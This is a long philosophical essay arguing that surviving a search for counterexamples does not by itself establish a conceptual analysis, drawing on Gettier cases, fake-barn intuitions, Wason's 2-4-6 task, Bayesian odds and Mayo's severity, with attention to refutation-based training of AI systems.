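# Why surviving counterexamples does not establish a positive philosophical analysis

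## Philosophical analyses, counterexamples and what a refutation reports

Philosophers often ask what something is, such as knowledge, justice or a game. One kind of answer is a philosophical analysis, the claim that a thing is an F (a game, say, or a case of knowledge) if and only if it meets certain conditions. Philosophers test an analysis by looking for counterexamples, which are possible cases where it gives the wrong answer. One good counterexample refutes it. If nobody finds one, the analysis might be correct, or it might be one of many wrong analyses whose counterexamples nobody has found yet. How much a failed search tells us has recently become a practical question, because researchers want to train AI systems on subjects that have no answer key, and counterexamples look like a possible source of feedback.

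Testing definitions by counterexample is at least as old as Plato. In the *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back one's debts. Socrates asks about a man who lends out a weapon while sane and wants it back after going mad. Returning it would repay the debt but would not be just. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, report that graduate students in philosophy still pass the time this way, with one proposing a definition, another offering counterexamples, and the first trying to repair the definition.

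### What an analysis claims

"If and only if" packs two claims together. The conditions are *necessary*, so nothing is an F without meeting them, and they are *sufficient*, so anything that meets them is an F. With G standing for all the conditions taken together, the analysis has this form:

Necessarily, for all x, x is F if and only if x is G.

The word "necessarily" matters because an analysis can fit every actual case and still be wrong. Suppose that every animal with a heart also happens to have kidneys. An analysis of having a heart as having kidneys would then fit every actual animal, but it would fail because there could be an animal with one organ and not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) explains that an analysis of knowledge should hold in all possible cases, not just the actual ones. Philosophers can therefore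 use invented stories as evidence, as long as the stories are possible.

An analysis of this form can go wrong in two ways. It is too broad if something could be G without being F, as with Cephalus and the weapon. It is too narrow if something could be F without being G. Drucker and Mahowald give a nice example of an analysis that is too narrow, "A game is an activity done for fun", and a counterexample from a language model: a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game at all. Poker is still a game. (The same analysis is also too broad, since people sing in the shower for fun.)

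Each counterexample combines a claim about what the analysis implies about the case, which is a matter of logic, with a *verdict*, a judgment about whether the case really is an F. A proposed counterexample can fail on either part. In the same experiment, a model attacked the idea that neighbors must live in "close proximity" by describing a rural family whose nearest neighbor is two miles away. The human raters rejected this counterexample, pointing out that two miles can be close in the countryside, so the analysis handles the case correctly.

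### One refutation in full

The best-known analysis in this tradition is that knowledge is justified true belief. A person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. If someone believes for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, they did not know that it would.

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that if S is justified in believing P, correctly deduces Q from P, and accepts Q because of that deduction, then S is justified in believing Q.

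Suppose Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. So Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and by the second assumption he is justified in believing it.

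But the president was wrong. Smith himself will get the job, and by chance he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know how many he has. So the sentence he deduced is true, he believes it, and he is justified in believing it. Yet he doesn't know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, and he based his belief on a count of someone else's coins.

All three conditions hold in this case but knowledge is missing, so the analysis is too broad. The case doesn't show that the analysis is also too narrow, so truth, belief and justification may all still be necessary for knowledge. Nearly all epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) accept the refutation. A few defend the old analysis, either by denying that knowledge is missing or by holding that the analysis's simplicity outweighs its failure to fit the case.

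In *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, Turri sets out the reasoning: if the analysis is true, then Smith (or anyone in his position) knows; he does not know; so the analysis is not true. This argument is deductively valid, which is why a single case can refute an analysis. Surviving a test gives no argument of the same strength. "If the analysis is true, nobody will find a counterexample; nobody has found one; so the analysis is true" is a fallacy, like concluding from wet streets that it must have rained.

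### What the refutation leaves out

A *refutational signal* is feedback limited to a yes or no on whether a search found a counterexample to a claim. For example, someone receives such a signal if they never read Gettier's paper and hear only that there is a counterexample to the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief.

A reader of the paper learns much more than that, including that luck plays some part in Smith's case. The reader can even extract a recipe from it, as Turri does, following the philosopher Linda Zagzebski: start with a justified belief, add bad luck that would normally make it false, then add good luck that makes it true after all. The story also suggests a repair. Smith reasoned from the falsehood that Jones would get the job, so perhaps knowledge is justified true belief that does not rest on any false step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample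 to that proposal. James, sitting in a park, sees what looks exactly like a dog and believes that there is a dog in the field. He is looking at a robot, but a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away. His belief is true, justified and apparently not inferred from anything, yet it still seems too lucky to be knowledge. The signal for the repair is the same "yes, refuted" as for the original analysis, and the theorist cannot learn from these two answers what to try next.

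The signal carries even less information when the answer is "no". A search found no counterexample, but one may still exist. Call an analysis in this position a *survivor*. Several analyses of the same concept, with different conditions, may all be survivors, so the signal can't show which of them is right.

Surviving counterexamples also does not show why an analysis's conditions belong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a biconditional that holds in every possible case would probably fall short of an analysis of knowledge, although philosophers disagree about what else is needed. Some want an account of what knowledge consists in, as a chemist might identify what a sample is made of. Others want an account of how the concept is structured in people's minds. On either view, an analysis must do more than sort cases correctly, which is all that a search for counterexamples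 tests.

An analysis can also survive every counterexample without showing that the concept deserves to be kept. A historian could in principle write an analysis of "witch" that matched how the judges at witch trials used the word in every case anyone could invent. The analysis would still give nobody a reason to go on classifying people that way.

### Three grades of difficulty

A signal this uninformative is worth learning from mainly because it is easy to obtain. Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025), in *The Paradox of Self-Consultation and A Theory of Epistemic Work*, point out that thinking up an analysis with no counterexamples is extremely hard, thinking up a counterexample to someone else's analysis is moderately hard, and checking a genuine counterexample once someone has supplied it is trivial. Gettier's readers needed only a few minutes to see his point, but after six decades of further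 work no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance.

This seems odd, because people who know what knowledge is should find all three tasks easy, and people who don't should find all three hopeless. Baumgaertner and Molyneux explain it by treating a person's grasp of a concept as a black box. The person can give it a case and get back a yes or a no, but can't see the rule behind the answer. To check a proposed counterexample, the person consults the box once and compares its answer with what the analysis implies. Finding a counterexample takes a series of such checks, until the box and the analysis disagree. Finding an analysis without counterexamples takes a series of those searches, one for each analysis tried.

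They also put this in logical notation. Let Falsify(x, y) mean that case x is a genuine counterexample to analysis y. The three tasks are then to settle the truth of these statements:

- Falsify(c, t), for a given case c and a given analysis t
- ∃x Falsify(x, t): some case refutes the given analysis t
- ∃y ¬∃x Falsify(x, y): there is some analysis that no case refutes

Each statement contains the one before it, and skill can't remove the difference. A brilliant theorist might find the right analysis at the first attempt, but confirming it by this method would still mean checking every possible case, which is the most work a search for a single counterexample can require. Baumgaertner and Molyneux compare the hypothesis that all ravens are black, which one white raven would refute but which can't be confirmed without looking at every raven. Since there is no obvious end to the cases a person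 could imagine, their model gives an early hint of why survival is so much weaker than refutation.

People often disagree about whether a counterexample succeeds. Drucker and Mahowald had five people, themselves and three philosophy graduate students, judge 60 counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. On average the raters accepted 32% of them, while the model, acting as judge, accepted 60%. Agreement between pairs of human raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One analysis defined "to accuse" as "to say someone did something wrong", and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted it, one thought it was an accusation that the analysis covered correctly, and one found the analysis itself ambiguous.

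These numbers don't flatly contradict Baumgaertner and Molyneux, whose claim is about genuine counterexamples, and the raters all accepted the poker player case. They judged most of the 60 invalid. But anyone who wants to use counterexamples as feedback has to separate the genuine ones from the invalid ones, and the raters often disagreed about which were which.

### Why counterexamples appeal to people who train AI

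A standard way to train AI models to reason is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the model's final answer to each problem, and the training process rewards correct answers. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the method as highly effective but largely confined to fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers.

Counterexamples already serve as a training reward in mathematics. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, removed one assumption from each of a set of true undergraduate theorems and kept the 4,707 results that passed their filters as false conjectures. The model had to produce an object that meets all the remaining assumptions but breaks the conclusion. Gettier's task has the same structure, since his case meets the three conditions but lacks knowledge.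 A short program then tested each object, typically in 132 milliseconds. A team member checked 177 of these decisions by hand and found that 97.7% were right. After training, a small open model's success rate on unseen conjectures rose from 30% to 50%.

No such program exists for knowledge or justice. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than forecasting or politics because philosophers never get feedback from later events about who was right. One of his suggestions is to use people's judgments of philosophical reasoning, since they may be able to recognize good reasoning that they could not have come up with themselves.

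The three grades of difficulty describe a gap of this kind, and they suggest a simple training scheme. One model proposes analyses, a second searches for counterexamples, and a human or automated judge gives the verdicts. The proposer loses reward whenever a counterexample succeeds. No one needs to know the correct analysis. A *refutation-trained system* is an AI system whose proposals are rewarded or penalized using only a refutational signal. Zouak and colleagues instead trained the model that searches for counterexamples. That model succeeds by producing a counterexample that someone can inspect, but a proposer succeeds only in the sense that no counterexample has defeated its analysis.

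### The argument

Unreliable verdicts would be a problem for such a scheme, and the disagreement among Drucker and Mahowald's raters suggests that the problem is real. But it is separate from the question of what survival shows. The discussion below therefore assumes, except where noted, that judges accept every genuine counterexample put to them and reject every false one. The question is whether surviving under these favorable conditions shows that an analysis is right.

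The argument is only that surviving counterexamples does not prove an analysis correct; survival might still be some evidence for it. The argument also does not address whether a concept is worth keeping, since an analysis of a bad concept can be correct.

1. An analysis of F is correct only if its conditions fit every possible case and also capture what being an F consists in.
2. A refutational signal reports only whether a search has found a counterexample to the analysis.
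3. Any actual search covers only some of the possible cases, and analyses that disagree elsewhere can agree on all of those. An incorrect analysis can therefore survive the same search as a correct one.
4. Even if a search covered every possible case, two analyses could fit all of them and still differ over what being an F consists in.
5. So the signal can be the same for a correct analysis and for an incorrect one (from 1 to 4).
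6. If a signal can be the same for a correct analysis and for an incorrect one, it does not by itself establish that an analysis is correct.
7. Therefore, surviving the search for counterexamples does not by itself establish that an analysis is correct (from 5 and 6).

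## Why refutation leaves many analyses standing

According to the argument's third premise, an incorrect analysis can survive the same search as a correct one. An experiment in Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960) shows how easily this happens. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule and asked them to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

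One student had to discover a rule that any three numbers in increasing order would satisfy. She tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. All four fit, so she announced, wrongly, that each number is two more than the one before. She then tried 2 6 10 and 1 50 99, which also fit, and wrongly announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. She made two more wrong announcements, both about equal steps between the numbers, before she tried 1 4 9 and found the rule after 17 minutes.

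Only six students were right the first time. Another 22 began with a wrong rule, most often "increasing intervals of two", and one never announced a rule. Those 22 had tried fewer than four sets on average before announcing a rule, while the six successful students had tried eight. But the kind of set they tried mattered more than the number. Any set that rises by two also rises, so a student who tried only sets of that kind would hear "yes" every time, no matter how many they tried.

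In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) show that a hypothesis that is too narrow can be refuted only by an example outside it that fits the real rule, and one that is too broad only by an example inside it that doesn't. If the real rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the students' habit of testing examples inside their hypothesis would have worked well, because 1 3 5 would have got a "no". Klayman and Ha therefore defend the habit as a reasonable default that fails badly on this task.

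A counterexample can satisfy the analysis it refutes, as Gettier's case does, or fail to satisfy it. A stressed poker player is a counterexample of the second kind to "a game is an activity done for fun", because he is playing a game but not for fun. Someone who tested that analysis only on things people do for fun might think of singing in the shower, which isn't a game, but would never think of the poker player.

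Of the 29 students, 21 eventually found the rule, but Wason told them whenever they announced a wrong one. Philosophers lack this help, and Wason remarks that in real life there is no authority to give it.

### Language models on the same task

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) gave twelve language models a version of the task with words instead of numbers. Each game began with three examples from a narrow category, and the hidden rule was a broader category containing it. A model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", all vertebrates, when the rule was "animal". On each of its 20 turns, the model could propose three more items and learn whether all of them fit, or guess the rule and learn whether the guess was right. A separate copy of the same model gave the answers.

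Over 100 games, the best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule 75% of the time, and the worst, GPT-5-Nano, 12%. Models that more often tested items outside their current hypothesis won more games. GPT-5.2-Chat expected the item to fit its hypothesis in 27% of its tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models that answer without reasoning at length first. The best of those models won 41% of its games. Errors by the answering copies don't seem to explain the differences. Most models got 85% to 95% of the answers right in a sample that a human checked, and games with a known error went about as well as games without one.

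The model Llama 4 Maverick relied heavily on guessing, making about seven guesses a game, and won about a third of its games. A reply of "incorrect" to a guess is the purest form of refutation, since it shows that the hypothesis is wrong but not where.

These are correlations, and a hard game might cause both poor testing and failure. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the style of testing matters, because the researchers changed how models tested. They used number rules, as in the original experiment, and prompted models either to try a set of numbers opposite in some respect to the last set or to keep track of two complementary rules at once. Among the six models that reasoned at length before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%.

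Newer models may well do better than any of these. But the better players choose examples on which their hypothesis and some rival disagree, and they can do this only with a rival they have thought of. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one hypothesis about the words themselves, such as their spelling or number of syllables, instead of the things they name. Any three examples share a great many properties, each of which could be the rule.

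### Counting the survivors

Suppose that only four features could matter to whether something is a game: whether it has rules, whether people do it for fun, whether it takes more than one person, and whether it takes skill. Each feature is either present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of case. A definition has to classify each kind as a game or not a game, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible definitions, counting definitions that agree on all 16 kinds as one.

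Each firm verdict on a new kind of case eliminates half of the remaining definitions. Ten verdicts therefore leave 64 definitions, and all 16 leave one.

| Features considered | Kinds of case | Kinds settled | Definitions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 65,536 |

The last row is the worrying one. Suppose people took part by choice in all 16 cases, and nobody mentioned it because nobody thought it mattered. Then someone asks about people whom a tyrant forces to play. If it could matter whether taking part is voluntary, each of the 16 kinds of case splits into a voluntary version and a forced one. The old verdicts settle only the voluntary versions. Because the 16 forced versions are open, 65,536 definitions fit the verdicts so far, as many as at the start.

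The settled cases also do not favor any particular answer about the rest. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a mathematical paper on how language models learn from examples, proves that a set of examples determines the answer to a new question if and only if all the hypotheses that fit the examples give the same answer to it. With ten of the 16 kinds settled, the 64 surviving definitions do not meet this condition for any of the six open kinds, because for each one, 32 definitions classify it as a game and 32 do not.

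Most of these definitions are admittedly silly. One of them counts something as a game if it has exactly one or exactly three of the four features. A theorist would sooner assume that a game is whatever has every feature on a short list of requirements. With four features there are only 16 such lists (counting the empty one), and four verdicts are enough to pick out the right one. If something with every feature except skill is still a game, skill is not on the list, and if it isn't a game, skill is on the list. The other three features can be tested the same way.

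A good assumption about what definitions look like can replace 12 of the 16 verdicts. But the assumption doesn't come from the verdicts, and it might be false, for instance if there were two quite different ways of being a game. Relying on only four verdicts also requires having the right features to begin with. If being voluntary matters and nobody has considered it, the four verdicts will lead to a short, tidy definition that is incorrect.

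People also tend to underestimate how many survivors there are, because they count only those they can think of. Language models have a similar weakness. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured it with puzzles for which every hypothesis that fit the data could be listed, such as finding arrangements of stacked blocks that match a view from above, or diagrams of what causes what. On puzzles with 125 and 160 correct answers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 gave only correct answers, but they kept repeating themselves and found only 58% to 79% of the answers, even with as many attempts as there were answers. In a test with logical formulas about genes, none of seven models found a valid formula with more than three logical operators until the researchers asked for formulas of a given complexity, and even then only four did. Anyone who proposes analyses this way could easily mistake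 the few survivors they keep producing for the only ones.

### What a refutation does to the odds

Counting the surviving analyses gives each the same weight, but a theorist usually finds some more plausible than others. A refutation should change these opinions according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

Say there are three analyses, A, B and C, and the theorist is sure that exactly one is correct. They give A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. Then someone finds a counterexample to A on which B and C both give the right answer. A drops to zero, and the other two share out its probability in proportion to what they already had:

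- B: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6
- C: 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4

The refutation has turned B from an unlikely analysis into the most probable one, but it doesn't support B over C. B was one and a half times as probable as C before the refutation, and it still is. The theorist's preference for B over C still rests entirely on the reasons they had at the start.

Now suppose that B and C go on to pass more tests together. For any new verdict E, Bayes' rule gives

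P(B | E) / P(C | E) = [P(B) / P(C)] × [P(E | B) / P(E | C)]

where P(E | B) is how probable the verdict would be if B were correct. If B and C both imply that the case is an F, the verdict is equally probable on either, and the last fraction is 1. A thousand such cases multiply the odds by 1 a thousand times. The result doesn't even need perfect judges, as long as their mistakes are no more likely if B is correct than if C is. (Shared successes can still raise B and C together, at the expense of rivals that fail. How far they do is a separate question.)

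Assuming that one of the three analyses is correct was also generous. A more cautious theorist might reserve a probability of 0.2 for an analysis nobody has thought of yet, and give A 0.4, B 0.24 and C 0.16. If A is refuted, B rises to 0.4, C to about 0.27 and the unknown analysis to about 0.33. If B is refuted too, the unknown analysis rises to about 0.56 and C to about 0.44. On this reckoning, a long run of refuted analyses should make a theorist more inclined to think that the right one hasn't been proposed yet, rather than more confident in the last one left. That seems a sensible reaction to the history of attempts to analyze knowledge.

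### Fake barns

Only a case where B and C imply different verdicts can change how likely one is relative to the other. Two well-known accounts of knowledge differ in this way on a famous case.

One of them is the repair that Gettier's story suggests: knowledge is justified true belief that doesn't rest on any false step. The robot dog seemed to refute this account, but its defenders can say that James did rely on a falsehood, that the thing in front of him was a dog, even if he never put it into words. The other account adds a *safety* condition instead. A belief is safe, roughly, if the person could not easily have gone wrong by forming it in that way. Smith could easily have gone wrong about the coins, since the number in his own pocket was an accident, and James could easily have gone wrong if the real dog had wandered off. Both accounts therefore deny that Smith and James know, and agree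 that ordinary people looking at ordinary dogs do, so no number of cases like these will show which account is right.

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes a man called Henry who is driving through the countryside. Henry sees a barn in plain view and says, correctly, that it's a barn. But he has just driven into a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He hasn't seen any of them yet, and he is looking at a real barn by luck. Does he know that it's a barn?

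Henry's belief doesn't seem to rest on anything false, so the no-false-step account implies that he knows. But he could very easily have looked at one of the fakes and made a mistake, so the safety account implies that he doesn't. This is the disagreement that the earlier cases could not produce. (A defender of the no-false-step account could add that Henry was tacitly assuming that whatever looks like a barn around there is a barn, which is false. That would bring the two accounts back into agreement, at the price of making it much less clear what a "step" is.)

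Goldman judges that Henry doesn't know. He points out that this counts against the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, and also against his own earlier theory, which required only that the fact cause the belief in the right way, since the barn does cause Henry's belief. He lists three other accounts that can give this verdict. One defines knowledge as being right non-accidentally, and another as having a justification that no further truth would defeat. The third, his new proposal, is that knowing something requires the ability to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. Because all three can handle the barn case, he needs other arguments to choose among them. He objects that "non-accidental" needs explaining, and that the second account would leave people knowing almost nothing, because some truth or other would defeat nearly any justification.

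### How firm are the verdicts?

The judges so far have been perfect, but real judges are far from perfect on Henry's case. Turri reports that philosophers' intuitions divide over whether he knows that he is looking at a barn, and that William Lycan holds that he does. Turri also offers a variant that supports saying Henry knows. A hooligan called Bad Henry drives into the same sort of district looking for a barn to destroy, and happens to fire his bazooka at the only real one. It is natural to say that he knew he was destroying a barn. If so, he knew it was a barn, even though his evidence was no better than the first Henry's. But the verdict on Bad Henry may not be trustworthy either. Turri cites experiments in which people were more willing to say that someone knew what an action would bring about when the result was bad, so disapproval might be producing the judgment.

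People who aren't philosophers tend to think that Henry knows. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, gave 234 people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York a version of the story with fake houses. In one variant the driver had not yet passed any fakes, and in another he had passed many. After dropping people who misread the story, they had 169 answers on a scale from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"). The average for the house was 4.11 when the driver had passed no fakes and 4.51 when he had passed many, compared with 5.05 and 5.19 for an ordinary cow in the same story. So the fakes made people a bit less willing to say that the driver knows, but most still leaned that way. People of 30 or under averaged 4.89 on the house, about the same as on the cow, while people over 30 averaged 3.64, close to the middle of the scale.

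This shows that the verdict on Henry is a poor way to choose between two theories, though it doesn't show that the public is right about him. Suppose the no-false-step account (B) has a prior probability of 0.6 and the safety account (C) has 0.4, and the judges say that Henry doesn't know, as C implies. By Bayes' rule, if judges get cases like this right 95% of the time, the probability of C rises to about 0.93, which nearly settles the matter. If they get them right 60% of the time, B and C each have a probability of 0.5. If they do no better than chance, the probabilities don't change.

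Goldman also raises the possibility that there is no correct answer about whether Henry knows. On his account, this depends on whether a fake barn counts as a relevant alternative, and he is drawn to the view that the meaning of "know" doesn't settle which alternatives count. Speakers may have different ones in mind. If so, even a perfect judge could not use the case to refute either of the two accounts that disagree about it.

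When an analysis gets a clear case wrong, theorists drop it or patch it until it gets the clear cases right. The surviving analyses therefore agree about the clear cases. Their remaining disagreements are mostly about unclear cases and cases nobody has thought of, where there are no firm verdicts to decide between them.

### Will more cases break the tie?

In principle, philosophers could eliminate more rival analyses by continuing to look for counterexamples. If two analyses disagree about a case that has a correct answer, one of them is wrong about it, and the case is a counterexample to that analysis. With perfect judges and unlimited time, a search would eliminate every rival except those that agree with the correct analysis on all possible cases. Choosing among the remaining analyses would require something other than cases.

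The reply also works in practice under some conditions, and it helps if the possible cases are few. Wason contrasts his task with an earlier one, in which people had to discover a rule about 81 cards that varied in shape, color, number of figures and number of borders. Suppose the rule is "red figures" and a player believes it is "red circles". Only nine cards have red circles, so a player who tests nothing else soon runs out and has to try something else, such as a red square. In Wason's own task, a player can keep testing numbers that rise by two without running out, and a philosopher can likewise keep inventing stories about knowledge.

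It helps even more if the answer doesn't depend on anyone's intuition. Chen and colleagues used real data on six yeast genes to count the logical formulas that could explain which gene deletions kill the cell. As they added results from deleting genes in pairs, the number of surviving formulas fell, and one fatal pair of deletions reduced it far more than the others did. Researchers can run such an experiment and check whether the yeast is alive.

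Philosophy occasionally has something comparable. Before 1963 few philosophers had considered a case like Smith's, and once they did, nearly all of them found the verdict clear. So a new case can break a tie between analyses if it was missing from the debate only because nobody had thought of it. But not every story modeled on Gettier's is as good a counterexample as the original. Turri's *Knowledge Judgments in "Gettier" Cases* surveys experiments on the examples that philosophers call Gettier cases, and finds that some are obvious cases of ignorance and others obvious cases of knowledge.

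The reply is much weaker when people already know which cases matter and can't agree about them. Changing the barns to houses adds hardly any evidence, since anyone who thinks that Henry knows will probably think the same about the man looking at the house. Ten independent verdicts, each 60% reliable and all on the same side, would shift the odds between two analyses by a factor of nearly 58, whereas ten versions of one disputed verdict shift them by a factor of only 1.5, as a single verdict would.

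Even a firm verdict on Henry would leave many rival analyses standing. Suppose everyone agreed that he doesn't know, because the fakes are too close. Goldman asks what to say if there are no fakes in Henry's district but there are some in Sweden. A safety account has to settle how close a fake must be to rule out knowledge. A version that sets the limit at ten miles and one that sets it at twenty would agree about both Henry and Sweden. Separating them would take a case such as a man looking at a real barn with the nearest fake fifteen miles away, and few people are likely to have a firm opinion about whether he knows.

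## When surviving a search for counterexamples counts as evidence

An analysis that has survived decades of attempts to refute it seems to deserve more trust than one that hardly anyone has tried to refute. A search for counterexamples can't distinguish between two surviving analyses that agree on every case it covers, but it might still raise the probability of both by lowering that of analyses that would probably have failed. If the increase can be large, survival might be good enough for most purposes, even if it never amounts to proof.

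### Popper and Salmon on what survival is worth

The philosopher of science Karl Popper called a theory *corroborated* if it had stood up to serious attempts to refute it. He didn't think that this made the theory probable. A bold theory can be false in more ways than a cautious one, which makes it less probable, and Popper wanted scientists to propose bold theories. He thought corroboration described a theory's past performance and gave no basis for predicting its future performance. But he thought it rational to act on the best-tested theory.

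In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) objects that these views don't fit together. Infinitely many generalizations are compatible with what we have observed so far, and they make different predictions. If corroboration implies nothing about the future, it gives us no reason to rely on one of them rather than another when we have to act. Popper's ally John Watkins had answered that a person choosing between two theories should take the better corroborated one, because there is nothing else to go on. Salmon replies that the person could also flip a coin or pick the theory with fewer letters in it. Popper said that nothing is more rational than critical discussion. Salmon points out that if no method of prediction has any justification, we could equally say that nothing is more rational than consulting fortune cookies.

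The same problem arises for philosophical analyses. Suppose two analyses that have survived counterexamples conflict over a new case, such as whether a committee can know something that none of its members knows. Popper's view lets us prefer the better-tested analysis, but it gives us no reason to expect it to be right about committees.

Popper's followers, the critical rationalists, have a reply. Mayo (2006) discusses Alan Musgrave's version in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*. Musgrave holds that if a hypothesis has survived our best efforts to refute it, we have a good reason to believe it but no reason to think it true or even probable. Pascal's wager similarly offers a reason to believe in God that isn't evidence that God exists. Musgrave admits that his defense of the rule is circular, and that someone could defend "believe anything said in a paper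 by Alan Musgrave" in the same way, but he thinks every general rule about what to believe has this problem. Mayo denies this, and also objects that a hypothesis can be the best tested so far when nobody has tested it much, for instance because it was the first one proposed.

Salmon also suspected that Popper was relying on an unstated belief that nature is regular. The blog post *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (Critical Rationalism, 2010) answers that this kind of realism is a conjecture like any other, which we should keep as long as it withstands criticism. That doesn't help much, because Salmon was asking why withstanding criticism is a reason to rely on anything.

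If the critical rationalists are right, surviving a search for counterexamples isn't even weak evidence that an analysis is correct. Anyone who wants to defend survival as evidence needs a different account of evidence from theirs.

### Severity

Mayo's own account is based on how likely the search was to find a counterexample. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and it would very probably have done worse on the test had it been false. She calls this probability the *severity* of the test.

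In a story of Salmon's, a physicist on a plane bet a stewardess that a boy's helium balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. She expected it to move back, as loose objects usually do, and she lost. Someone who tested the theory that all loose objects move back only on cups, pencils and bags would never have found a counterexample, because these are all heavier than air. The balloon tested the theory much more severely than a large number of such objects would have.

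Bayes' rule shows how much severity matters. Suppose a theorist gives an analysis a probability of 0.2 of being right, in the sense of sorting every possible case correctly. If it is right, it is certain to survive, because the judges are perfect. If it is wrong, suppose the search has a 70% chance of finding a counterexample, so the analysis survives 30% of the time. Then

P(right | survived) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.45

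| Chance of catching a wrong analysis | Probability after one search | After two independent searches |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Mayo would not put it this way, because she uses severity to measure how well people have probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, and she generally avoids giving hypotheses prior probabilities. Readers who share her doubts can ignore the prior of 0.2 and look only at how much survival multiplies the odds that the analysis is correct. It multiplies them by about 1.05 if the search catches 5% of wrong analyses, by 3.3 if it catches 70%, and by 20 if it catches 95%.

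So survival can be strong evidence. But the refutational signal is the same in all three rows of the table, since each search found no counterexample. The difference between 0.21 and 0.83 comes entirely from knowing how good the search was, which the signal doesn't include. This is why the argument's conclusion is only that survival doesn't establish an analysis *by itself*.

One way to measure how good a search is would be to give the searchers analyses known to be wrong, without telling them the counterexamples, and count how many they refute. This would probably overestimate their ability, because the analyses we know to be wrong are the ones whose faults somebody has found, and the faults nobody has found are likely to be harder to find.

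A search that catches 70% of wrong analyses on average may also catch some kinds much more often than others. Suppose half of the wrong analyses are badly wrong, and the search catches 99% of those. The other half are slightly wrong, failing only in a few strange cases, and the search catches 41% of them. An analysis that survives still has a probability of 0.45 of being right. The probability that it is badly wrong has dropped from 0.4 to about 0.01, while the probability that it is slightly wrong has risen from 0.4 to 0.54. We should then be confident that the analysis is either right or slightly wrong, with slightly wrong being more likely.

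### Searching again

The last column of the table assumes that the second search is as likely to catch a wrong analysis the first one missed as the first was to catch any wrong analysis. This is rarely true if the same person does both. People tend to return to the same kinds of cases, and so do language models, which kept repeating themselves on the puzzles of Chen and colleagues. If a second search by the same person catches only a tenth of the wrong analyses that got past the first, the probability that the analysis is correct rises from 0.45 to 0.48. An independent search as good as the first would raise it to 0.74.

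Davey's *There Are No Bad Lots* has a good example of why repeating the same search may not help. Someone who knows little about a forest's wildlife searches it for Bigfoot by day and finds nothing. Perhaps Bigfoot doesn't live there, or perhaps he comes out only at night. Searching on more afternoons won't help decide between these explanations. The searcher has to go at night or in another season, or leave hidden cameras.

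A blind spot like this limits how much repeated searching can support an analysis. Suppose one in ten wrong analyses fails only on kinds of cases that a particular searcher never thinks of. The probability that a surviving analysis is right then can't rise above 0.71, however many times that person searches. Adding more people removes this limit only if some of them think of different cases, and philosophers who learned the subject from the same few dozen examples may not.

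Testing an analysis against old counterexamples is the extreme case of a repeated search. A theorist who designs an analysis to get Gettier's case right can't count that case as a test it has passed, because the analysis would have passed whether or not it was correct. Mayo makes the same criticism of researchers who search their data for a pattern and then cite the same data as evidence for it.

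### When "none found" means "correct"

For some subjects, a search for counterexamples can be perfect. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked language models to work out hidden *regular expressions*, formulas that describe sets of strings, such as any number of a's followed by a single b. The model saw some strings that belonged to the set and some that didn't, and proposed a formula. A program called the teacher then compared the proposal with the hidden formula and returned strings on which they disagreed.

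There are infinitely many strings, so the teacher can't try them all. Instead, it turns each formula into a simple machine with a fixed number of states, and combines the two into a third machine that accepts exactly the strings on which they disagree. If the third machine accepts nothing, there is no counterexample of any length. This works because, by a standard result, if two such machines have *m* and *n* states and disagree on any string, they disagree on one with fewer than *m* + *n* letters. Two nine-state machines that agree on every string of up to 17 letters therefore agree on all strings.

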